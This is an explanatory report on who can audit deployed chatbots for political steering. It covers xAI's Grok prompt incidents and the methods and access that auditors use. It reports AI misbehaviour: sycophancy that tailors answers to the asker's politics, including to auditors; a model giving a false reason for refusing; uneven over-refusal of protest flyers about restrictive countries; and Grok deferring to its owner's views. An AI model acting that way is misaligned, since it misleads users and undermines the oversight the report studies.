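# Who has standing to audit deployed AI models for ideological steering

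## What ideological steering is, and what standing to audit it requires

Ideological steering occurs when a developer, an owner or a government deliberately moves an AI model's answers toward a political view. The models in question are those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which people increasingly use to learn about public affairs. A company can steer a model through its training data, instructions that users never see, the sources the chatbot consults, or filters on its answers. Users can rarely detect steering from the answers alone. An audit is a systematic check for steering, and there is no settled view of who may conduct one, with what access, or with what consequences for the company.

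### Grok in 2025

Some of the best-documented cases concern Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on his social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a shortstop's statistics. Users noticed at once because the replies were public and out of place.

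xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's message. It takes precedence over what the user types, and most providers keep it confidential, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*. The change had bypassed the company's code review, xAI wrote in the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. The company promised to publish its prompts, revise its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. It did not disclose who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out.

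Nobody outside xAI could test this account, since the prompt was not public. When users asked Grok, it said in one reply that its creators had instructed it to raise the topic, but this is poor evidence because language models readily invent statements about their own instructions. xAI's account was also its second such explanation in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that the company had blamed an unauthorized change in February too.

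xAI then put its prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which gave outsiders something to check. When users complained in early July that Grok had tilted to the right, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, could tie the complaint to a particular edit, an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. In the same week Grok produced replies that praised Adolf Hitler and embraced the name "MechaHitler", as PolitiFact documented. xAI traced these to an update on the night of 7 July, which had brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

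In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison compared that explanation with the prompts xAI had published. One of the lines xAI blamed, about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", appeared nowhere in the history of the repository, which xAI's staff were updating by hand. The dates of changes are also uncertain. In the edits that Neumann and colleagues reproduce, xAI deleted a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July, but press accounts date its return to 15 July. Because the repository was updated by hand, the date of an edit may not be the date it began to affect users.

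The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters at the New York Times recreated Grok's earlier behavior. They took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model and receives answers. With the questions, they included system prompts that xAI had used at various dates. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok gave no answer, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left, according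 to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

There was also evidence of intent. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok told a user the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk said he would fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of his own. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, attributes the change in Grok's politics mostly to retraining, but the system prompt is the better-supported cause of the shift that the Times measured. Grok's answers shifted when the reporters changed the prompt, and a version that xAI sold to businesses without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.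 However, such a re-test is only as reliable as the record of past prompts, in which Willison had just found a gap.

### Steering and lean

A political lean is a measurable tilt in a model's answers, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering requires intent but may have no measurable effect, so a model can lean without being steered or be steered without leaning. Brookings found that most mainstream chatbots still lean left when they answer political quizzes, which its researchers find unsurprising given how much training text comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. That lean could have arisen without anyone choosing it, although someone may have chosen not to correct it.

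Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the log showed a search of Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*, Willison thought it likelier that the model had inferred that Musk's opinions were relevant, because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, than that the system prompt had told it to consider them, which was the simplest explanation. Such an instruction would have been steering, while the inference would have been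 a lean toward the owner's opinions that no one had ordered. The user would have read the same reply in either case.

xAI had published no system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, and did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. A few days later it gave an account close to Willison's guess, and it added a line requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis", as Willison, in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, records. The account is plausible. But the decisive fact was the absence of an instruction, and outsiders had to take the company's word for that only days after learning that its published prompts were incomplete.

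Tests of a model's outputs can therefore show that it leans ideologically, but they seldom show by themselves that someone steered it. Showing steering requires evidence about decisions, such as internal instructions, guidelines for the people who rate answers, or a change in the answers that follows a documented change to the product.

Steering in this sense is not automatically wrong. A company may sell an openly conservative or progressive chatbot, and local law requires some restrictions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure how far one provider's model departs from its competitors and expressly decline to judge whether the departure is legitimate. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* argues that government should not decide what ideological slant companies give their models, but that the public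 should know what the slant is. On that view, audits should mainly look for hidden slants, and disclosed ones are less of a concern.

### Where steering can enter

People use a deployed model, which is the trained model together with its hidden instructions, search tools, filters and personalization. An auditor with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs of this system. White-box access also includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and sometimes the training data.

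Steering can first enter a model through its training data. A developer can include, exclude or emphasize sources, and the effect spreads through the model's weights, so an auditor can't point to a passage that shows it. The useful evidence is the dataset and the record of how staff selected it, but outsiders see very little of either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on disclosure, found that training data remained opaque, as in the two earlier editions. Even an auditor who had the data would still have to establish intent, since a dataset can be lopsided simply because nobody balanced it.

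The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on people's ratings of its answers or on a written statement of how it should behave. This stage leaves evidence in the guidelines for raters, the ratings and the statement. Companies often subcontract the rating work, so contractors may hold some of this evidence. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI published a detailed specification of intended behavior, and Meta had committed to publishing one. The America First Policy Institute objects that even the published documents are not detailed enough to tell whether a model behaves as its developer says it should.

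Outsiders can still detect the effect of fine-tuning. Arbabi and Kerschbaum retrained a small open model on mixtures of answers from Claude and from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose official version is evasive on topics sensitive in China. The larger the share of DeepSeek's answers, the further the retrained model moved from other models on those topics, and the shift was detectable after a single pass through the data. The experimenters knew what caused the shift because they had introduced the cause themselves, but an outside auditor would see only the shift.

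The system prompt is the easiest place to steer a model, since an employee can change it in minutes by editing text. It is also the easiest to audit if the company keeps and shares a complete history, but few companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found no disclosure of system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, but without the descriptions of the tools available to the model. Using an API does not necessarily avoid hidden prompts, since Willison found that GPT-5 received the current date through one even when he supplied his own system prompt. Regulators may see more than the public does. Chan's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that companies signing the code commit to including the system prompt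 in their Model Reports.

A company can also steer a chatbot by deciding which sources it searches or cites. Users can see the citations but not the ranking rules or the list of permitted outlets. Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social, cited the same handful of outlets for every query Brookings tried, and they often had little relevance to the question. All the outlets were conservative, yet the chatbot's quiz answers were left of center. An auditor who measured only the political lean of its answers would have missed the intervention.

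Output filters are separate software that blocks or replaces what the model produces. Users see a refusal or an evasive answer, while the company keeps the rules and the logs. Examining the weights would not reveal such a filter, because it sits outside them, but comparing deployments can. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 China-sensitive questions to DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own service and to a copy hosted by Amazon. The answers from DeepSeek's service differed markedly from those of the other models, while the Amazon copy's did not. On sensitive American topics, the two deployments were nearly indistinguishable. The same pattern appeared on questions about Meta, where the company's chatbot stood out and the openly available Llama 4 model did not. This places the cause somewhere in the provider's own version of the product, but does not show whether it was a filter, a prompt or additional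 training. The method also needs a second copy of the model, which closed products such as ChatGPT do not offer.

### The four parts of standing

Because the evidence is so scattered, an auditor needs standing, or a recognized claim to audit, as well as curiosity and technical skill. Standing consists of the authority to ask questions, the access needed to answer them, enough independence to be believed, and a way to get problems corrected.

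An auditor's authority may come from a statute, a contract or the company's consent. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but a reporter cannot compel xAI to release its internal records. Auditors also need access to the part of the system where the steering was introduced. An auditor with the model's weights but not its prompt history could not have resolved the July episode. Finally, auditors need independence from the company, which xAI lacked when it investigated itself in May, despite having full access. They also need independence from political parties and governments, which may want a model steered their way.

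A route to correction means that somebody must act on the findings. xAI's promise to publish its prompts came without one. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of summer 2026, the company had last updated its prompt repository in December 2025. Outside researchers who relied on those prompts could not force the company to resume publishing them.

Standing in this sense is broader than the legal right to sue. A plaintiff in an American federal court generally has to show a concrete injury, which is hard for someone whose only complaint is a slanted answer. A newspaper can run a useful audit without having been injured. Lawsuits matter mainly as one way to gain access. The America First Policy Institute cites the case of a teenager who died by suicide, in which the public learned that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm only because his family's lawyers obtained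 the record.

Several kinds of institution have some claim to audit. The table includes two routes under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that act on 31 August 2026. Other European authorities act under separate laws, as in the French investigation of X and Grok.

| Auditor | Source of authority | What the auditor can receive |
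|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers and journalists | Public availability of the product | Answers, and whatever the company publishes |
| The AI company | Ownership | All parts of the system and its records |
| Evaluators the company admits | Agreement with the company | Staff-like access within an agreed scope |
| Paid auditors under the DSA | EU law and a contract with the company | Data and explanations needed for the audit |
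| Vetted researchers under the DSA | Approval by a national regulator | Non-public data for research on systemic risks |
| US federal and state authorities | Statutes and purchasing contracts | Records they can demand by law or contract |
| European authorities outside the DSA | Criminal, data protection and other law | Evidence they can compel in an investigation |

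## How outside researchers test a chatbot's politics

Outside researchers have produced much of the published evidence about chatbots' politics. Their audits follow roughly the same steps. They choose a set of political questions, send them to the model repeatedly to see whether the answers are stable, and score the answers. They then compare the scores with those of another model or an earlier version, or with public opinion. The researchers' choices at each step can change the result.

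Researchers choose early on whether to test a chatbot through its API or its consumer app. Through the API, they can use a script to send thousands of questions under fixed settings, but they usually bypass the app's system prompt, search tools and personalization. The app is what people actually use, but it limits how many questions a user can ask, and the company may change it partway through a study, so that the audit in effect tests two products. This happened to States United, an American organization that works on elections. Its *AI and Elections* reports that around 2 February 2026 Google's AI began to return lists of links instead of summaries, and that the change seemed more pronounced for questions about elections.

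Brookings tested consumer chatbots in late 2025. Its researchers opened a new chat for every question and turned off memory of earlier chats where they could. Because of query limits, they used the paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gab's Arya but the free versions of Gemini, Llama and Truth Search. Some of the differences they found may therefore be differences between paid and free products.

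### Questionnaires

Researchers most often use a questionnaire written for people. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate their agreement with 62 statements and are placed on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz uses 16 questions to sort Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Brookings gave both to seven chatbots, asked each question three times, and entered the most frequent answer.

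If a chatbot refused to choose an option, the researchers told it to choose one, up to five times. Most did so after one or two reminders. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes picked an option while stating that the choice was arbitrary. Such answers are weak evidence of what a chatbot would tell someone who wanted help understanding a tax bill. OpenAI has similarly criticized the quizzes for rarely resembling what people ask chatbots, and both it and Anthropic have built their own tests.

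The two quizzes also disagreed about Grok. On the Political Compass Test it had moved clearly to the right since 2024, when the researcher David Rozado ran the same test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the conservative social network Gab built, landed in Pew's most conservative category. However, its answers varied between repeats on 42.5% of the questions, and the quiz result doesn't reflect this because the researchers entered only the most frequent answer to each question.

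The Political Compass Test is lopsided because agreeing moves the score to the right on 36 statements and to the left on only 20. A model that agreed with every statement would score about 0.26 points right of center on a scale from −2 to 2. Most chatbots still score on the left, so this flaw can't explain their lean.

Advocates rely on these questionnaires too. For its March 2026 brief, the America First Policy Institute ran no test of its own but cited earlier research in which 23 of 24 models leaned left across 11 political tests. The institute called on Congress to require developers to publish their models' intended values and the results of neutrality evaluations. Its claim of systematic left-wing bias largely depends on whether such tests are valid, though the case for disclosure doesn't depend on that figure.

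### How the asker changes the answer

A questionnaire score is usually read as the model's own political position. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the score also depends on who seems to be asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the questioner's apparent beliefs. A model that does this in ordinary conversation may also do it during an audit.

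In April 2026, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API, without a system prompt. They first asked each model 1,643 questions with no introduction: the 62 Political Compass statements, 25 items from Pew's typology, and 1,556 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of Americans. For nearly all the survey questions, the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

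They then took 587 of the questions, including the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most, and asked each one under six conditions that differed only in the introduction. One condition again had no introduction. In another, the question followed the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and in a third the asker was a progressive Democrat. The other three introductions came from a researcher at a progressive think tank, a researcher at a conservative one, and a university researcher auditing AI. The two phases produced 9,858 and 21,132 responses, or 30,990 in total.

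Törnberg and Schimmel scored the survey questions by measuring whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly what share of the answers would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into the other.

When the prompt did not introduce the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 most partisan questions, they were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%, so every model was closer to Republicans on most of the questions. The drop ranged from 28 to 62 percentage points across the models. Every model except GPT-4o also moved to the right of center on the Political Compass Test.

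The progressive introduction had a much smaller effect. It raised the share of answers closer to Democrats to between 85% and 93%. The average shift to the right, measured by Wasserstein distance, was about eight times the shift to the left. One reason is that models that already give mostly Democratic answers have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual audit prompt isn't neutral, because models infer that the asker expects a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. When they asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

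The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The 75% figure is close to the rate at which the models sided with Democrats in their own answers, so the models may have just reported the answer they rated as correct. They also placed the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. The researchers accept that this probably explains some of the effect but doubt that it explains all of it.

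Earlier findings that chatbots lean left still hold, but they are narrower than many readers assumed. They describe how models answer quiz questions from someone who has revealed no politics. Models gave nearly the same answers when askers introduced themselves as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree as when they gave no introduction, so the findings probably hold for many users. They do not show that a model has one fixed position, or that it gives left-leaning answers to users who have said they are conservative.

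An audit of steering also has to rule out sycophancy as a possible cause of slanted answers. A company could shift the answers that many users receive by making its model more or less sycophantic, without changing how it treats any political subject. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker's identity and report how much the answers change. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, suggested in Fortune (2025) that developers reduce the effect by avoiding personalized responses to political questions.

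### Matched requests

Instead of asking a model for its opinions, auditors can use paired prompts, two requests that are identical except for the political side. They might ask for a speech supporting one party's candidate, then one supporting the other's, and check whether the model helps equally with both. Auditors don't have to say what a neutral speech would contain, but the two sides may differ in ways that justify some difference in the answers.

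The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applied this design to governments. The Board, a group of experts who review Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The study covered ten places, five that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the researchers used the same seven requests with four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

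When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The gap varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones. When the models were asked for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, their overall refusal rate was 41% for both groups of places.

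Matched requests can also show that a model's explanation for a refusal is false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one refusal wrote that it could not produce such material about "any other political leader" for a protest. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, so the refusals did not come from a rule that it applied to all leaders.

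The Oversight Board says it can't tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else produced the gap. Taiwan's result suggests that local speech law isn't the whole explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other permissive places. The models may be responding to how sensitive a subject appears in their training data, or to its connection with China.

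The Board also did not test chatbots as people use them. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, turned off those services' optional safety filters, and used its own one-line system prompt. Meta funds the Board, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes, and one of the ten models was Meta's. The Board published that model's 30-point gap along with the others, but a reader who distrusts the funding arrangement would want someone else to repeat the test.

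### Ratings and political Overton windows

Researchers can judge which way a chatbot's answers lean by asking Democrats and Republicans to rate them. If both groups agree that an answer favors one side, the finding doesn't depend on a researcher's own idea of the political center. But these ratings measure perceived slant, and an accurate answer can look slanted to people who dislike it. Because recruiting a balanced panel is also slow and expensive, many auditors have another language model score the answers, then check a sample by hand.

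Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, used a model to score more than 17,000 essays. They checked 248 themselves, and the model's ratings matched theirs about 90% of the time on a simplified two-way scale. This shows that the model could reproduce the judgment of two researchers, but not that people of differing politics would have agreed with its ratings.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi measured the range of views a model will express, as well as its usual position. The Overton window is a term from political theory for the range of ideas a society treats as acceptable to voice. To map a model's window, they asked it for a short essay on each Political Compass statement, first with no role and then in eight extreme roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. They plotted how far the essays moved in each direction and calculated what share of the compass the resulting shape covered.

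The windows of the 27 models in the results covered between less than 1% and about 67% of the compass. Two models with similar default positions could differ greatly in range, which an ordinary questionnaire would miss. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R both sat well to the left and toward the libertarian end when given no role, but Gemini's window covered 67.5% of the compass and Command R's covered 24.5%. Users would get similar answers if they asked either model for its view, but Gemini would be much better at giving them the best case for an opposing one.

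Most models would not argue convincingly for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. This might be because a developer trained them not to, or because they were bad at playing the role, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Its method is still useful for finding steering by exclusion, where a chatbot sounds moderate but won't make certain arguments.

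### Comparison without a neutral point

All of these tests need a standard, whether the center of a quiz, the views of a party, or equal treatment of two sides. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's June 2026 method needs no agreed neutral point because it compares one company's model with models from other companies. Its results for DeepSeek and Meta helped show where in a product a restriction might be. How strongly those results can support a finding of steering depends on how the method works.

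The auditor picks a target model, a group of baseline models from different developers, and a subject on which the target is under suspicion. A language model writes the questions, and every model answers the same ones. A second piece of software, an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. For each question, the auditor calculates the average distance between the target's answer and the other models' answers:

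distance for question *i* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ) / *m*

Each *d* is the distance from the target's answer to one baseline model's answer, and *m* is the number of baseline models. The average over all questions is the target's deviation score. A statistical test checks whether that score is higher than the baseline models' own scores by more than chance would explain.

Distance alone can mislead, because a model with an unusual writing style will also lie far from the rest. The method therefore adds a second measurement, in which a language model grades each answer for evasiveness, refusal and framing. For each question, the auditor subtracts the other models' median grade from the target's grade, then takes the median of those differences. Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat a deviation as well supported only when it appears in both measurements.

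The official DeepSeek-R1 service had a deviation score of 0.056 on the China-sensitive questions, compared with 0.023 for the baseline models. On a ten-point scale, the two judge models placed it six and seven points further toward censorship than its peers. Meta's chatbot deviated by about two and a half points on questions about Meta.

The researchers also treated each of the eight models in turn as the target, to check for false positives. On questions about sensitive American topics, the distance measurement flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, but neither judge confirmed the result. An auditor who used only the distance measurement could have wrongly accused both models in public.

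A confirmed deviation can't by itself distinguish steering from lean, since differences in training data could also produce it. Comparing two deployments of the same model, as the researchers did with DeepSeek-R1, rules out many such explanations. The method can also miss steering. If every company steered its model in the same direction, or if all the models shared a lean, the baseline would move with them and no single model would stand out. The method would therefore tend to miss the left lean that questionnaires find across the industry. The result also depends on which models form the baseline, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that a group of mostly Chinese models might have given a different result for DeepSeek.

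### How many answers an audit needs

Small audits can easily mistake chance for a change in politics. Suppose that a model gives left-leaning answers 50% of the time, and an auditor wants to know whether a new version does so 55% of the time. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real change. For those two requirements, the standard formula uses the values 1.96 and 0.84:

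answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The auditor therefore needs about 1,560 independent answers from each version, or 3,120 in all. Finding a ten-point change would take only about a quarter as many, so an audit can detect a blunt intervention much more easily than a subtle one.

Asking a short list of questions many times won't produce 1,560 independent answers, because a model usually gives the same answer when it sees the same question again. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 500 questions four times under each of three conditions. Typically, all four answers were identical, so the later ones added almost no information.

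Statisticians correct for the correlation between repeated answers by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of times each question is asked and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question. An auditor who poses each of the 62 Political Compass statements 25 times gets 1,550 answers. If the correlation is 0.9, the divisor is 22.6, so the 1,550 answers carry about as much information as 69 independent ones.

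Repeating each question shows how stable the answers are, and putting the same questions to both versions lets the auditor count how many answers changed. But the result applies only to the 62 statements tested. To say something about a model's politics in general, the auditor needs more questions on more subjects. The Oversight Board's test has the same limit, because it includes thousands of responses but compares only five restrictive places with five permissive ones.

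### Auditing the sources

Some recent audits examine what a chatbot cites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in Politico Magazine in September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the prompts concerned elections and involved twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer labeled a cited site as partisan.

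The overall figure is more reliable than the ranking of chatbots, because each chatbot gave only 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Copilot in 54.2%, a difference of four answers that could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard built the test around known partisan sites, so the results don't show how often chatbots cite such sites in ordinary use.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so there was more of their material to find, which could explain the gap without a political preference. Novaknown notes that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This commercial interest is a reason to have someone else check the prompts and answers, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

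In May, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a larger test. It put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". That figure combines three faults, so it is a poor measure of political bias. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when answers were biased, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left, while Grok mostly favored the right.

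Among these organizations, Brookings made its work the easiest to check. It posted each chatbot's individual answers online and followed the wording of an earlier study so that readers could compare the two. It is less specific about its funding, saying only that it has "a diverse array of funders", but anyone who suspects it of favoring one side can rescore its data.

### Terms of service and safe harbor

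Cost rarely prevents an outside audit. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi spent about $350 on access to commercial models and ran the open ones on their own computers. The greater risk is that the company will close the researcher's account.

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to collect answers from the consumer app automatically, get around safeguards, or use a model's answers to build a competing model. The ban on building competing models could conceivably cover Arbabi and Kerschbaum's retraining experiment, which used answers from Claude, although a small research model hardly competes with Claude. Asking ordinary political questions through a paid API seldom breaks any rule, but testing the app at scale often does. Creating accounts for fictional users with different political histories may also break the rules, though it is the obvious way to find out whether personalization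 changes the answers. The terms therefore push researchers toward testing the API rather than the app that people use.

Breaking a chatbot's terms of service isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that researchers would not violate the main US anti-hacking law by breaking websites' terms to test for discrimination. But the company can still suspend the account or sue for breach of contract, so a university's lawyers may advise against the project.

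In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a safe harbor for good-faith research on AI systems. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules for disclosing their findings, and would not suspend those researchers' accounts. To stop companies from favoring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualified, or researchers could appeal suspensions. Several companies already offered similar protection to people who reported security flaws, but this usually didn't cover tests of political bias.

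A company could withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing result, and the promise would still leave the auditor with only black-box access. For political audits, the most useful protection would be explicit permission to use automated queries and fictional accounts in the consumer app, because that is where a user's history, the system prompt and the search tools act together.

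## How much access an auditor needs

An outside researcher with permission to question the consumer app at scale would still see only questions and answers. AI companies hold much more evidence and resist sharing it, partly to protect trade secrets. How much of it an auditor needs depends on where the steering was introduced and whether the audit has to show only that the model has an ideological lean or also that someone intended it.

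### Levels of access

An auditor using the consumer app sees the deployed model as users do but can't separate the effects of its parts. The API lets auditors write their own system prompt but usually omits several of those parts.

Some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model must answer "agree" or "disagree" and always gives the more probable word. It will answer "agree" whether that word's probability is 55% or 90%. If a company pushed the figure from 55% to 90%, an auditor would need the probabilities to notice the change.

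Auditors with access to a model's internal activations can train a small program, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them, such as those that accompany a lie. With the weights, auditors can also run the model without the company's prompt and filters, retrain it, or compare it with an earlier version. The training data shows what the model learned from. Evidence of the company's decisions and instructions is in its old system prompts, guidelines for raters, approval emails and the memories of its staff.

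*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 30 kinds of access, from API queries to interviews and attendance at meetings. Its minimum is API access with generous query limits. The proposal concerns safety and security, but most of the list would work equally well for a political audit.

| Where steering enters | Access that would show the effect | Access that would show the cause |
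|---|---|---|
| Training data | App or API | The dataset and records of how staff selected it |
| Fine-tuning | App or API, ideally with an earlier version for comparison | Fine-tuning data, ratings and guidelines for raters |
| System prompt | App, or API if it uses the same prompt | Complete prompt history |
| Choice of sources | App with search turned on | Ranking rules and lists of permitted outlets |
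| Output filters | App, compared with an unfiltered copy | Filter rules and logs |
| Personalization | App accounts with different histories | Stored user profiles and the rules for using them |

### Why an API test may not describe the product

Most large audits use the API, so their value depends on how closely the API matches the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app between March and May 2026. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. They asked each question five times, opened a new chat for every query, turned off memory, and submitted the app and API requests within seconds of each other.

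The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the apps. Their repeated answers also agreed more often, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8% in the apps. Some individual gaps were much larger. One test of sycophancy gives the model two versions of a personal dispute, with right and wrong reversed, and measures how often it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the app. Since sycophancy can also change political answers, an API audit might badly underestimate how far the app adapts to a user's politics.

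Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably close it. The remaining causes could include how a company routes requests, late filters, or a different version of the model, none of which an outsider can observe. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running the same version, and none of their tests measured political lean.

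Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) provide a narrow political example. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, they asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about "genetic interests" and migration, which mainstream biology rejects. In late October 2025, ratings from Grok 4's web version ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100. About two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. Through the API, the average rating was 24.8 both times.

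An auditor who used only the API would have reported that nothing had changed. xAI published no explanation, although on 7 November Musk had reposted a claim that the company had updated Grok's system prompts. By February 2026 the difference had reversed. A newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged 75 through the API but answered zero on the web in 13 of 15 attempts, without giving reasons. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction. They tested a single claim and entered the web prompts by hand, so their results are weak evidence about Grok's politics in general, but they show how differently two versions with the same name can answer.

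*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies also update models without announcing it, so a model can change while keeping the same name. An audit therefore describes one interface during one period. Testing the app directly avoids the mismatch but takes longer. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, collecting the 3,120 answers needed to detect a five-point change would take more than two and a half days. They also turned off memory, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the personalization that many users have.

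### Trading access for data and computing power

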